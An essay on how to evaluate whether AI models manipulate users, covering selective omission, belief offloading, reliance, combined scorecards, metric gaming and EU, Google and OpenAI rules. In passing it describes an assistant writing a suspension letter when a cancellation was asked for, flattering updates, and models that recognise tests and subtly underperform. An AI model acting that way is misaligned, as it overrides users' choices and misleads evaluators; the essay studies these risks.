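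An evaluator will often be unable to tell whether an AI system left something out deliberately. But she can measure what the omission did, by supplying the missing facts and seeing how far the belief returns. Suppose a woman is 40% sure that a congestion charge would reduce traffic in her city. An assistant tells her five true facts, all in favour, and she becomes 70% sure. The evaluator then shows her three true facts that the assistant left out, and she drops to 50%. If $b_0$ is her credence at the start, $b_1$ her credence after the assistant's answer and $b_{\text{all}}$ her credence after all eight facts, the share of the change that came from selection is

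$$\frac{b_1 - b_{\text{all}}}{b_1 - b_0} = \frac{70 - 50}{70 - 40} = \frac{20}{30}$$

So 20 of the 30 points came from selection, and the full evidence supports only a 10-point rise.

As with the hidden vaccine side effects, an accuracy score could reward the omission. If the city introduces the charge and traffic falls, her 70% forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.09, whereas a 50% forecast would have received 0.25.

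The order of the facts may also matter, because people may give too much weight to whatever they read last. A second group should therefore read all eight facts at once, in random order. If that group ends at 55%, selection accounts for 15 points, and the other 5 probably come from the woman having read the unfavourable facts last. The evaluator also needs a fair list of omissions, because almost any answer will look slanted if she looks only for facts against the charge. Independent researchers should compile the relevant facts before they see the answer, and the evaluator should then supply every fact the answer missed, including those in favour.

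Every answer includes some facts and leaves out others, but this selection can distort a little or a lot. Breakey accepts that nobody has unlimited time, and doesn't count leading with one's best points as rational manipulation. Suppose the assistant had room for only five facts and chose three in favour and two against. If the facts on each side carry equal weight and the woman follows Bayes' rule, she would end at about 45%, which is 5 points from where all eight facts would have left her, instead of 20. Breakey also thinks that limited time is a weaker excuse in long or repeated conversations. That applies to most assistants, since a user can keep asking questions as long as she likes.

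The listener's expectations also matter. Breakey points out that people expect salespeople to give only one side, and that courts tell jurors lawyers must keep some evidence from them. A bank could reduce the problem by clearly labelling its assistant as a sales tool. An evaluator can check whether the label works by asking customers, before they start, whether they expect the assistant to mention the fund's disadvantages.

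### More facts than anyone can check

Supplying every relevant fact can give users more claims than they have time to check. The fact-heavy version of GPT-4o in the 2025 UK experiments made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Checking 25 claims at two minutes each would take 50 minutes, so a user would have to accept most of them on trust, even if every one were true.

An evaluator can ask users for the reasons behind their new belief to find out whether they understood the case or were only overwhelmed by it. She might ask the woman why she thinks the charge would work, which reason matters most, and what would change her mind. A user who can say only that there was a lot of evidence has learned that a case exists but can't judge how good it is.

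The answers are hard to interpret without a comparison, because people often forget their reasons and keep the conclusion. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer couldn't describe a study that shows it. Some users may also repeat the assistant's sentences without understanding them. The evaluator could therefore give one group 25 claims in ten minutes and another group the same claims over a week, with time to look things up. If both groups end up equally confident but the slower group gives better reasons, the faster pace reduced understanding without reducing persuasion.

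### Good arguments that nobody asked for

Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic, even though philosophers usually treat it as the respectful way to change a mind. It is paternalistic when the persuader acts from distrust of the other person's ability to decide, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on the other person's own business. For example, a man might ask an assistant to convert a steak recipe to metric units and receive a well-sourced case for giving up red meat. The case may be sound, and accepting it may improve his health, but he didn't ask for advice about his diet.

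Philosophers who share Tsai's concern disagree about why such persuasion is wrong. Tsai thinks it is wrong because it undermines the value of the person's life. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, argues that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. If the reply is right, an evaluator can learn most of what she needs by asking users beforehand which subjects they want an assistant to raise. On Tsai's account, she would also have to find out why the developer made the assistant argue and whether the message came across as condescending.

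Assistants should sometimes volunteer arguments, because staying silent can also be disrespectful or dangerous. Galley (2026) argues in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that giving people reasons on moral matters is an essential way of recognising that they can reason. If a patient mentions that she takes simvastatin and asks for a breakfast recipe with grapefruit juice, a good assistant will warn her about the interaction without being asked.

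An assistant intrudes much further when it changes what a user has decided to do. In one experiment in *When History Overrides Intent*, the assistant drew on earlier exchanges and wrote a suspension letter instead of a cancellation letter. Three-quarters of participants sent it, including 11 who still said they wanted to cancel. Some of the others may have changed their minds for good reasons, but they had not asked the assistant to reconsider the decision.

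Unrequested persuasion can weaken judgment if it settles a question before the person has begun to think about it. To test for this, an evaluator can give users a sound counterargument and a flawed one, then compare how much each changes their confidence. Suppose people who asked for the case against red meat lose 14 points of confidence after the sound counterargument and 4 after the flawed one, while people who received the case unasked lose 10 and 9. The second group still responds to counterarguments but barely distinguishes the good one from the bad one. The test requires someone to decide which counterargument is sound. Even if both groups did equally well, the result would not refute Tsai's argument, because condescension can be wrong even when it leaves a person's reasoning intact.

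### Belief offloading

An assistant can also do the reasoning for a user who is happy to let it. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, start from cognitive offloading, which means using something outside one's head to save mental effort, such as keeping passwords on a computer. In belief offloading, a person relies on an outside source to form, keep or revise a belief that then guides what she thinks and does. They give three conditions:

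1. **Dependence.** She adopts the belief at least partly because of how the AI presented or recommended it.
2. **Commitment.** She reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. **Sustained conformity.** Her later reasoning and actions stay in line with what the AI originally told her.

Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who asks an AI where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. She goes there, keeps going, and comes to see herself as part of a "posh" crowd, although her own priorities would have led her to the cheaper ALDI. If the AI had compared the shops' prices and quality and left the choice to her, she would have handed over only the search and kept the final say, which the researchers call delegation.

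The paper first says that belief offloading requires all three conditions, but later says that dependence and commitment may be enough and that sustained conformity marks the point where the belief has become stable. This inconsistency matters for measurement because an evaluator can check the first two conditions within a day, but checking the third requires contacting people again weeks later.

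The conditions are also too broad to identify a problem on their own. A patient who learns from an assistant that simvastatin interacts with grapefruit juice and stops drinking it for good meets all three. Guingrich and colleagues try to distinguish AI from ordinary testimony by saying that AI frames claims in ways the person would not have produced independently, but a pharmacist does that too. Guingrich and colleagues do accept that some offloading is harmless.

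Their account is more useful on people who keep a belief only because the AI keeps affirming it. An evaluator could test for this by having an assistant reverse its answer without giving a reason, and counting how many users reverse theirs. Some of these reversals would be sensible, since a reliable source's change of mind is evidence. But a user who had understood the original reasons would at least ask what was wrong with them. Guingrich and colleagues report no experiment, so their paper doesn't show how common belief offloading is.

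### What people hand over in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto looked for related patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. A transcript rarely shows what a user values or does next, so they mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

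One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates:

| Category | What it involves | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms or creates false beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
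| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each category. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Users typically asked for this kind of help, such as a judgment on whether a partner was in the wrong or a message they could send word for word, and they rarely pushed back.

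Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users choose which conversations to rate, so the sample is not typical. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average in all three categories. Approval fell below average where the transcript showed that users had acted against their own values because of what the AI said, or had adopted a judgment that was not their own. But it stayed above average where users had apparently come to believe something false. People can't regret a false belief until they discover that it is false.

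The study only partly concerns accurate influence, since its most common severe category involves false beliefs. It also doesn't count a lost skill as disempowering unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on her values. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered by this definition, and deferring to others is not a harm in itself. Its closest measure of weakened judgment is a separate rating for dependence on the AI, which was severe in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. But a single transcript can't show whether a user's judgment has worsened.

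### Taking the assistant away

Researchers can only find that out by testing people without the assistant. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) did this with news items, each a headline and a picture, half of them real and half AI-generated. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, participants judged four items alone, discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Of the 105 people who began, 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks.

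People were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help. But their unaided accuracy just after using it was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session, almost entirely because they missed more of the fakes.

The study's other results make it less certain that this was a loss of skill. Rani and colleagues regard accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, as a cleaner sign of what people had learned. This starting accuracy fell by 6.8 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so it may not have fallen at all. They accept that tiredness after the conversations may explain part of the larger drop. Because everyone used the chatbot, the study also can't rule out boredom or harder items as causes. It gives no sign that a month of correct answers taught people to spot fakes, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbot damaged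 a skill they already had.

A better test would randomly assign some people to practise without the assistant, then test everyone unaided on new items a month later. The results might look like this:

| Group | Unaided accuracy at the start | Unaided accuracy a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant | 60% | 58% |
| Practised alone, then saw the answers | 60% | 66% |

The accuracy of the assistant's users fell only 2 points, to 58%, but they ended 8 points below people who had practised. A third group that neither practised nor used the assistant would help to explain the gap. If that group's accuracy also fell to 58%, the assistant did no damage, but its users missed the benefit of practice.

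How an assistant helps may matter as much as whether it helps. In the study by Rani and colleagues, participants whose chatbot asked more guiding questions were better at spotting fakes before each session's help ($r = 0.46$), and those whose chatbot gave the answer at the start were worse ($r = -0.31$). During the assisted part, guiding questions had a slight negative correlation with accuracy that was too small to distinguish from zero. These correlations are exploratory, and the chatbot may simply have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. But they suggest that a developer who optimises only for assisted accuracy might choose a style that teaches people less.

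### Is it irrational to rely on a better source?

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as she has good reason to think someone else has it. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If physicists have to trust one another, a layperson who insists on judging everything for herself will often be less rational than one who defers.

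There is a serious objection to treating all reliance as harm. If an assistant correctly identifies 95% of fake photographs and a woman working alone identifies 66%, she will make more mistakes by thinking for herself. Relying on the assistant also saves her time.

But Hardwig's argument depends on the person having good reason to trust the source, and a source that was reliable last year may not be reliable now. A developer can replace the model or accept money from advertisers. One reply to Hardwig is therefore that reliance is acceptable as long as the person can still notice when the source fails.

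*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rely less on an AI that has often been wrong. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The study used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants still relied on the AI.

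| | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answer after each conversation | Persuaded 67% of the time | Persuaded 21% of the time |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned which AI to trust when they received feedback. Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time was at least as persuasive as one that had been right every time. But feedback didn't protect people when a previously accurate AI argued for a wrong answer. In the first experiment, 24 participants encountered this after the AI had been right four times, and they moved an average of about 46 points toward the wrong answer.

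Jones and colleagues chose questions that people found difficult. Students in a preliminary study got only 47% right when choosing between two options, no better than guessing, so participants had little knowledge with which to catch the AI's mistakes. In the easier quiz by Liu and colleagues, participants became slightly warier of a deceptive model. People therefore probably need either feedback or some knowledge of their own to notice when a source is failing, and relying on an assistant can gradually remove that knowledge. It may also make people less aware of what they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

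The ability to notice failure is a better standard than complete independence, but it is too demanding for individuals. A patient can't detect most of her surgeon's mistakes, so she reasonably relies on other doctors, inspectors and courts to notice them. Similarly, an assistant's users could rely on outside auditors, as long as the auditors don't depend on the same assistant.

An evaluator can measure how well users are protected against an assistant's errors by making a test version start giving wrong answers after weeks of right ones. She would count how many wrong answers users accept before they begin to check, and compare that number with the number for people who are new to the assistant. The questions should be harmless, and participants should agree in advance that they may be deceived.

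### How much accuracy is independence worth?

In the photograph example, people who practised alone reached 66%, and the assistant's users reached 58% without it. Suppose those users reach 80% with its help. If they have it for a share $a$ of the pictures they see, their average accuracy is

$$0.80a + 0.58(1-a)$$

This is higher than 66% whenever $a$ is above about 0.36. If only average accuracy matters, most people should use the assistant and accept the loss of skill.

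Like the Brier score, this average counts every case equally unless the evaluator adds weights. She might give more weight to breaking news, such as a fake election-day announcement that the polling stations have closed, because an assistant may be least reliable about the most recent events. She could also require a minimum unaided accuracy.

The calculation also counts a person's own judgment only as a backup for when the assistant is unavailable. Many people value it for other reasons. The woman may want to make up her own mind about the congestion charge because she has to live with the result and defend her vote to her neighbours, even if an assistant would choose better. No experiment can determine how much accuracy she should give up to decide for herself. She might gladly rely on an assistant for which medicines interact with grapefruit juice but refuse to let it decide how she votes.

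## Combining the measures into one report and a decision

An evaluator deciding whether an assistant is fit for release should start with the questions people ask it, then choose the measures. A woman might rely on the assistant for facts about her medicines but not for how to vote, and no single measure suits both kinds of question.

### Drawing and sorting the questions

The evaluator takes a random sample of real conversations from users who have consented, removes identifying details, and lists each claim or choice that a user asked about. If she made up the questions herself, she would probably favour ones with neat answers. To compare two assistants, she should draw half the questions from each one's users and ask both assistants all of them, because the two may attract different kinds of users, such as investors and patients.

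A random sample contains few of the rare questions that matter most. If one question in 200 concerns a drug interaction, a sample of 400 will contain about two. The evaluator can add 40 more drug-interaction questions and report them separately, so that they don't skew the results for ordinary use.

Independent raters then sort the questions before anyone sees the assistants' answers:

| Kind of question | Example | Measures that suit it |
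|---|---|---|
| Settled | Does simvastatin interact with grapefruit juice? | Brier improvement, with gain and harm shown separately |
| Uncertain | Will this fund beat a savings account over ten years? | Spread across equally accurate answers, excess movement, and the Brier score once the outcome is known |
| Value | Is a congestion charge fair? | Approval after disclosure, comparison with deliberation, and spread across answers that both sides accept |

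Raw influence, counts of manipulative tactics and a later test without the assistant apply to all three kinds.

Many real questions need to be split into parts. Someone who asks whether to vote for the congestion charge is asking both whether traffic would fall and whether the charge is fair. When raters disagree about whether a question is settled, it is safer to treat it as uncertain, because otherwise the evaluator would score one side of a live dispute as correct. But a developer could exploit this by disputing every question its assistant gets wrong, so the evaluator should publish which questions she reclassified as uncertain and why.

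Measuring the spread requires many readers. With three answers to each of 40 questions and 100 readers per answer, an evaluator needs 12,000 readings, or 1,200 people if each reads ten answers. Most evaluators will have to measure the spread on only some of the uncertain questions.

### A scorecard for two assistants

Suppose the sample contains 200 settled questions, 120 uncertain ones and 80 about values. The evaluator randomly assigns 400 people to each of two assistants and gets these results:

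| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw influence | 30 points | 12 points | 4 points among people who only answered twice |
| Brier improvement | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.12) | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | 0 if users learned nothing |
| Average spread across equally accurate answers | 4 points | 22 points | 3.7 points by chance |
| Approval after disclosure | 85% (82% to 88%) | 55% (50% to 60%) | |

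The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. A's spread is about what chance alone would produce, and B's users may have learned nothing about the settled questions.

A looks more dangerous than B on raw influence, but B looks more dangerous on the other three measures. A's accuracy score shows how it could change people's beliefs so much without misleading them. If A's users start at 50% and end 80% sure of whatever it tells them, and A is right 80% of the time, their accuracy improves by an average of 0.8 × 0.21 − 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.09. B's users end only 62% sure, and if B is right 60% of the time, their accuracy improves by about 0.01. Both groups are about as confident as they should be, but A's users know much more.

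The evaluator should not simply count three results against one, because some of them may share a cause. If B's provider earns a commission on certain products, and B's normal answers open with whatever favours those products, this could explain both the large spread and the low approval once users hear about it. The evaluator should look for the cause, since removing it might fix both results.

### When the measures disagree

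Suppose instead that the disclosure reveals that A read customers' private messages to find the arguments most likely to convince them, and only 25% of its users approve. The other entries stay the same, so its users' beliefs are still more accurate than those of B's users and still barely depend on which accurate answer they read.

A developer might want to combine the results into a single score out of 100. One way is to leave out raw influence, express the Brier improvement as a share of the largest possible gain (0.25 for someone who starts at 50%), subtract the spread from 100, and use the approval rate as it stands:

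| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36 | 4 |
| Consistency across accurate answers | 96 | 78 |
| Approval | 25 | 55 |
| Total with equal weights | 52 | 46 |
| Total if approval counts for half and the others for a quarter each | 45.5 | 48 |

A wins with equal weights, and B wins if approval counts for half. The data can't determine which weights are right. Whoever picks them is deciding whether an assistant may make people better informed by a method that most of them reject, and readers can't see that decision in the total. The scales matter as much as the weights. For example, few assistants will have a spread above 30 points, so subtracting the spread from 100 gives almost every assistant a high score for consistency.

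A better method is to set a minimum standard for each measure before the test. The evaluator might require a Brier improvement of at least 0.03, a spread of no more than 10 points and approval from at least half of users. On the original scorecard, A passes and B fails. After the change, both fail, but for different reasons, and A's developer knows what to fix. The developer can stop A from reading private messages and repeat the test. If the Brier improvement stays at 0.09 and approval recovers, the two measures no longer conflict. If the improvement falls to 0.04, someone has to decide whether the lost 0.05 was worth the intrusion, and should record the reasons.

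Minimum standards are value judgments too, but readers can see them and argue about them. If the minimum is 50% approval, an assistant with 51% passes and one with 49% fails, although a test of 400 people is too small to distinguish the two. The rule should therefore specify in advance what happens when an interval includes the minimum, such as testing more people before release.

### Gaming the measures

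Once a release depends on these figures, developers have a reason to improve the figures without improving the assistant. The easiest way to raise an accuracy score is to answer only easy questions. Suppose A's improvement of 0.09 is an average of 0.16 on the easier half of the settled questions and 0.02 on the harder half. If A declines the harder half and the evaluator averages only over the questions A answers, its score rises to 0.16. If the evaluator instead counts each declined question as zero improvement, the score falls to 0.08. But this rule also penalises an assistant that rightly tells a patient to ask her pharmacist, so the evaluator has to list in advance the questions that an assistant should decline.

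Vague language can give an assistant good scores on several measures at once. If it says of every fund that "it could do well, though there are risks", no fact-checker can mark it wrong, and readers stay near 50% whichever version they see, so raw influence and spread are both close to zero. The evaluator can detect this by requiring a minimum gain on settled questions, because vague answers teach people very little. The evaluator can also require the assistant to give a probability on uncertain questions, and score it later. But "60%" can sound more precise than the evidence is, and an assistant with good reason to be unsure will look worse than it deserves.

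The spread compares answers to the same question, so it misses an assistant that steers people by choosing the topic. A bank's assistant could always describe a fund fairly but mention it in 30% of conversations about savings accounts, compared with 5% for an assistant that earns no commission. To detect this, the evaluator has to compare whole conversations and test users' beliefs about subjects they never raised. That requires reading more of people's private conversations and judging which changes of topic were useful, since a warning about taking simvastatin with grapefruit, given to someone who asked for a grapefruit recipe, would also count as a change of topic.

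Developers can easily train an assistant to win approval, even by accident. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited. In its explanation, OpenAI mentioned improvements meant to make better use of user feedback. An evaluator can reduce the risk by having independent people write the disclosures and collect the ratings, and by withholding individual ratings from the developer so that it can't train the assistant on them. The drawback is that the developer also loses its best evidence of which conversations users came to resent.

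A developer can train an assistant to avoid every tactic on a published list and still let it choose facts that favour one side. Showing users the missing facts would reveal this, but compiling them would take a day of expert work per question, or 40 days for 40 questions, and some of the fact lists would soon need updating.

Keeping the test questions secret makes most of these tricks harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. Publishing the questions after each round and replacing them is a reasonable compromise. Secrecy may not be enough if a model can recognise a test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets laws on advanced AI, describes a model that can understand, if prompted, that it is being evaluated, and may subtly underperform when instructed to. The framework gives this as an example of its lowest tier of loss-of-control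 risk. Running the test inside ordinary conversations with consenting users would make it harder to recognise, but users who know they may be in a test may be more careful than usual.

### What the EU's ban on manipulation asks for

Existing rules ask for some of this evidence, but none of them asks for the whole scorecard. The closest to a legal test is the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, in Article 5(1)(a). Germany's Federal Network Agency, in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, explains that the conditions are cumulative, so a system breaks this rule only if it meets all of them. The wording below follows the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*:

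| Condition | Measures that could supply evidence |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Counts of tactics, fact-checks, and tests that change the assistant's hidden goal |
| The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Harm to accuracy, and the share of a belief change that came from omitted facts |
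| People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken | A randomised comparison of what people do |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | None of the measures here, since it requires evidence of lost money, damaged health or similar |

Suppose 60% of customers invest in a fund after a slanted answer and 45% after a balanced one. The slant then leads about 150 more of every 1,000 customers to invest. If the slanted answer left out a charge that cost each of them £20, a court might not call the harm significant, but it probably would if the charge were £5,000. The article gives no figure for "appreciably" or "significant".

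The ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. This fits the article's phrase "the objective, or the effect", although the word "purposefully" leaves some room for argument. If intent isn't required, measures that ignore it, such as harm to accuracy, are useful evidence. High approval would be a weak defence, because the article makes no exception for people who are later glad they were manipulated.

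The European Commission (2025) approved draft guidelines on the banned practices in February 2025. They were not binding, and the Commission had not yet formally adopted them when the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarised them that month. The guidelines cover manipulation in the same section as the related ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to report results for vulnerable users separately, since average approval of 85% could hide much lower approval among, say, people in debt.

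### The EU code for general-purpose models

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of a code of practice under the same Act is for providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and does not cover AI systems such as assistants. A bank that builds an assistant on someone else's model therefore has to comply with Article 5, while the chapter concerns the model's provider.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers that follow the code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Under the chapter, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. If scoring users' accuracy becomes standard practice, a provider may find it hard to defend an assessment based on raw influence alone.

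The measurement methods are still early and unsettled. At its third meeting, the Commission's taskforce of companies that signed the code discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A provider needs to do this before it can choose its test questions.

### Google's threshold

Google's April 2026 framework leaves belief change out of its general description of the risk, but the threshold still refers to systematic and substantial changes that occur in "identified high stakes contexts" over the course of people's interactions with the model. These changes must also be reasonably likely to result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google does not say how large a change must be to count as substantial. It calls the threshold exploratory and says that the threshold may change substantially.

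According to a footnote in the framework, "additional" harm in all its misuse thresholds means harm compared with a baseline without generative AI. To apply the threshold, an evaluator would therefore need a comparison group using something like an ordinary web search with no AI summaries. Showing that a new model manipulates people no more than last year's would not be enough. The evaluator would also need repeated conversations, measures of behaviour, and some evidence that the influence was manipulative.

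The company's researchers collected some of this evidence in their nine experiments. But the framework treats manipulation as a way people might misuse a model, so it is poorly suited to an assistant that has drifted into flattering its users without anyone misusing it.

The company also decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold. It sets an earlier "alert threshold" that triggers a closer look, and a model that reaches the main threshold needs a written safety case before public release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review by frontierrisk, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. Publishing minimum standards before each test and the full scorecard afterwards would partly answer this objection.

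### OpenAI's treatment of persuasion

OpenAI has removed persuasion from its main safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which concentrates on three areas of dangerous capability. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now handle persuasion through usage restrictions or as a wider social and regulatory issue. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

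OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its public summary for the EU code, does include harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines the risk as arising from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. The framework has three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach is exploratory, and that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing models beforehand.

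That view is sensible for influence operations, which often become visible only when many accounts act together, but it is less convincing for an assistant that steers its own users. Monitoring can find tactics in transcripts, but it can't show what users believed beforehand, what they would have believed after a different answer, or whether they would approve if they knew what the assistant had left out. A randomised test before release can measure all three.

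The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, comes closer to the other measures. An earlier summary by OpenAI lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among the rules' aims. An evaluator could test this by changing the assistant's hidden goal. The 29 October 2026 revision, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, made human agency one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Testing people after a month without the assistant would measure part of that ability directly.

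According to Zvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revised rules also tell a model to check with the user when it expects that she might not endorse her own request on reflection. The nearest existing measure is approval after disclosure, though it concerns what the assistant did to her beliefs, not what she asked it to do. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new rules, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, so an evaluator should test how a model behaves rather than assume it follows them.
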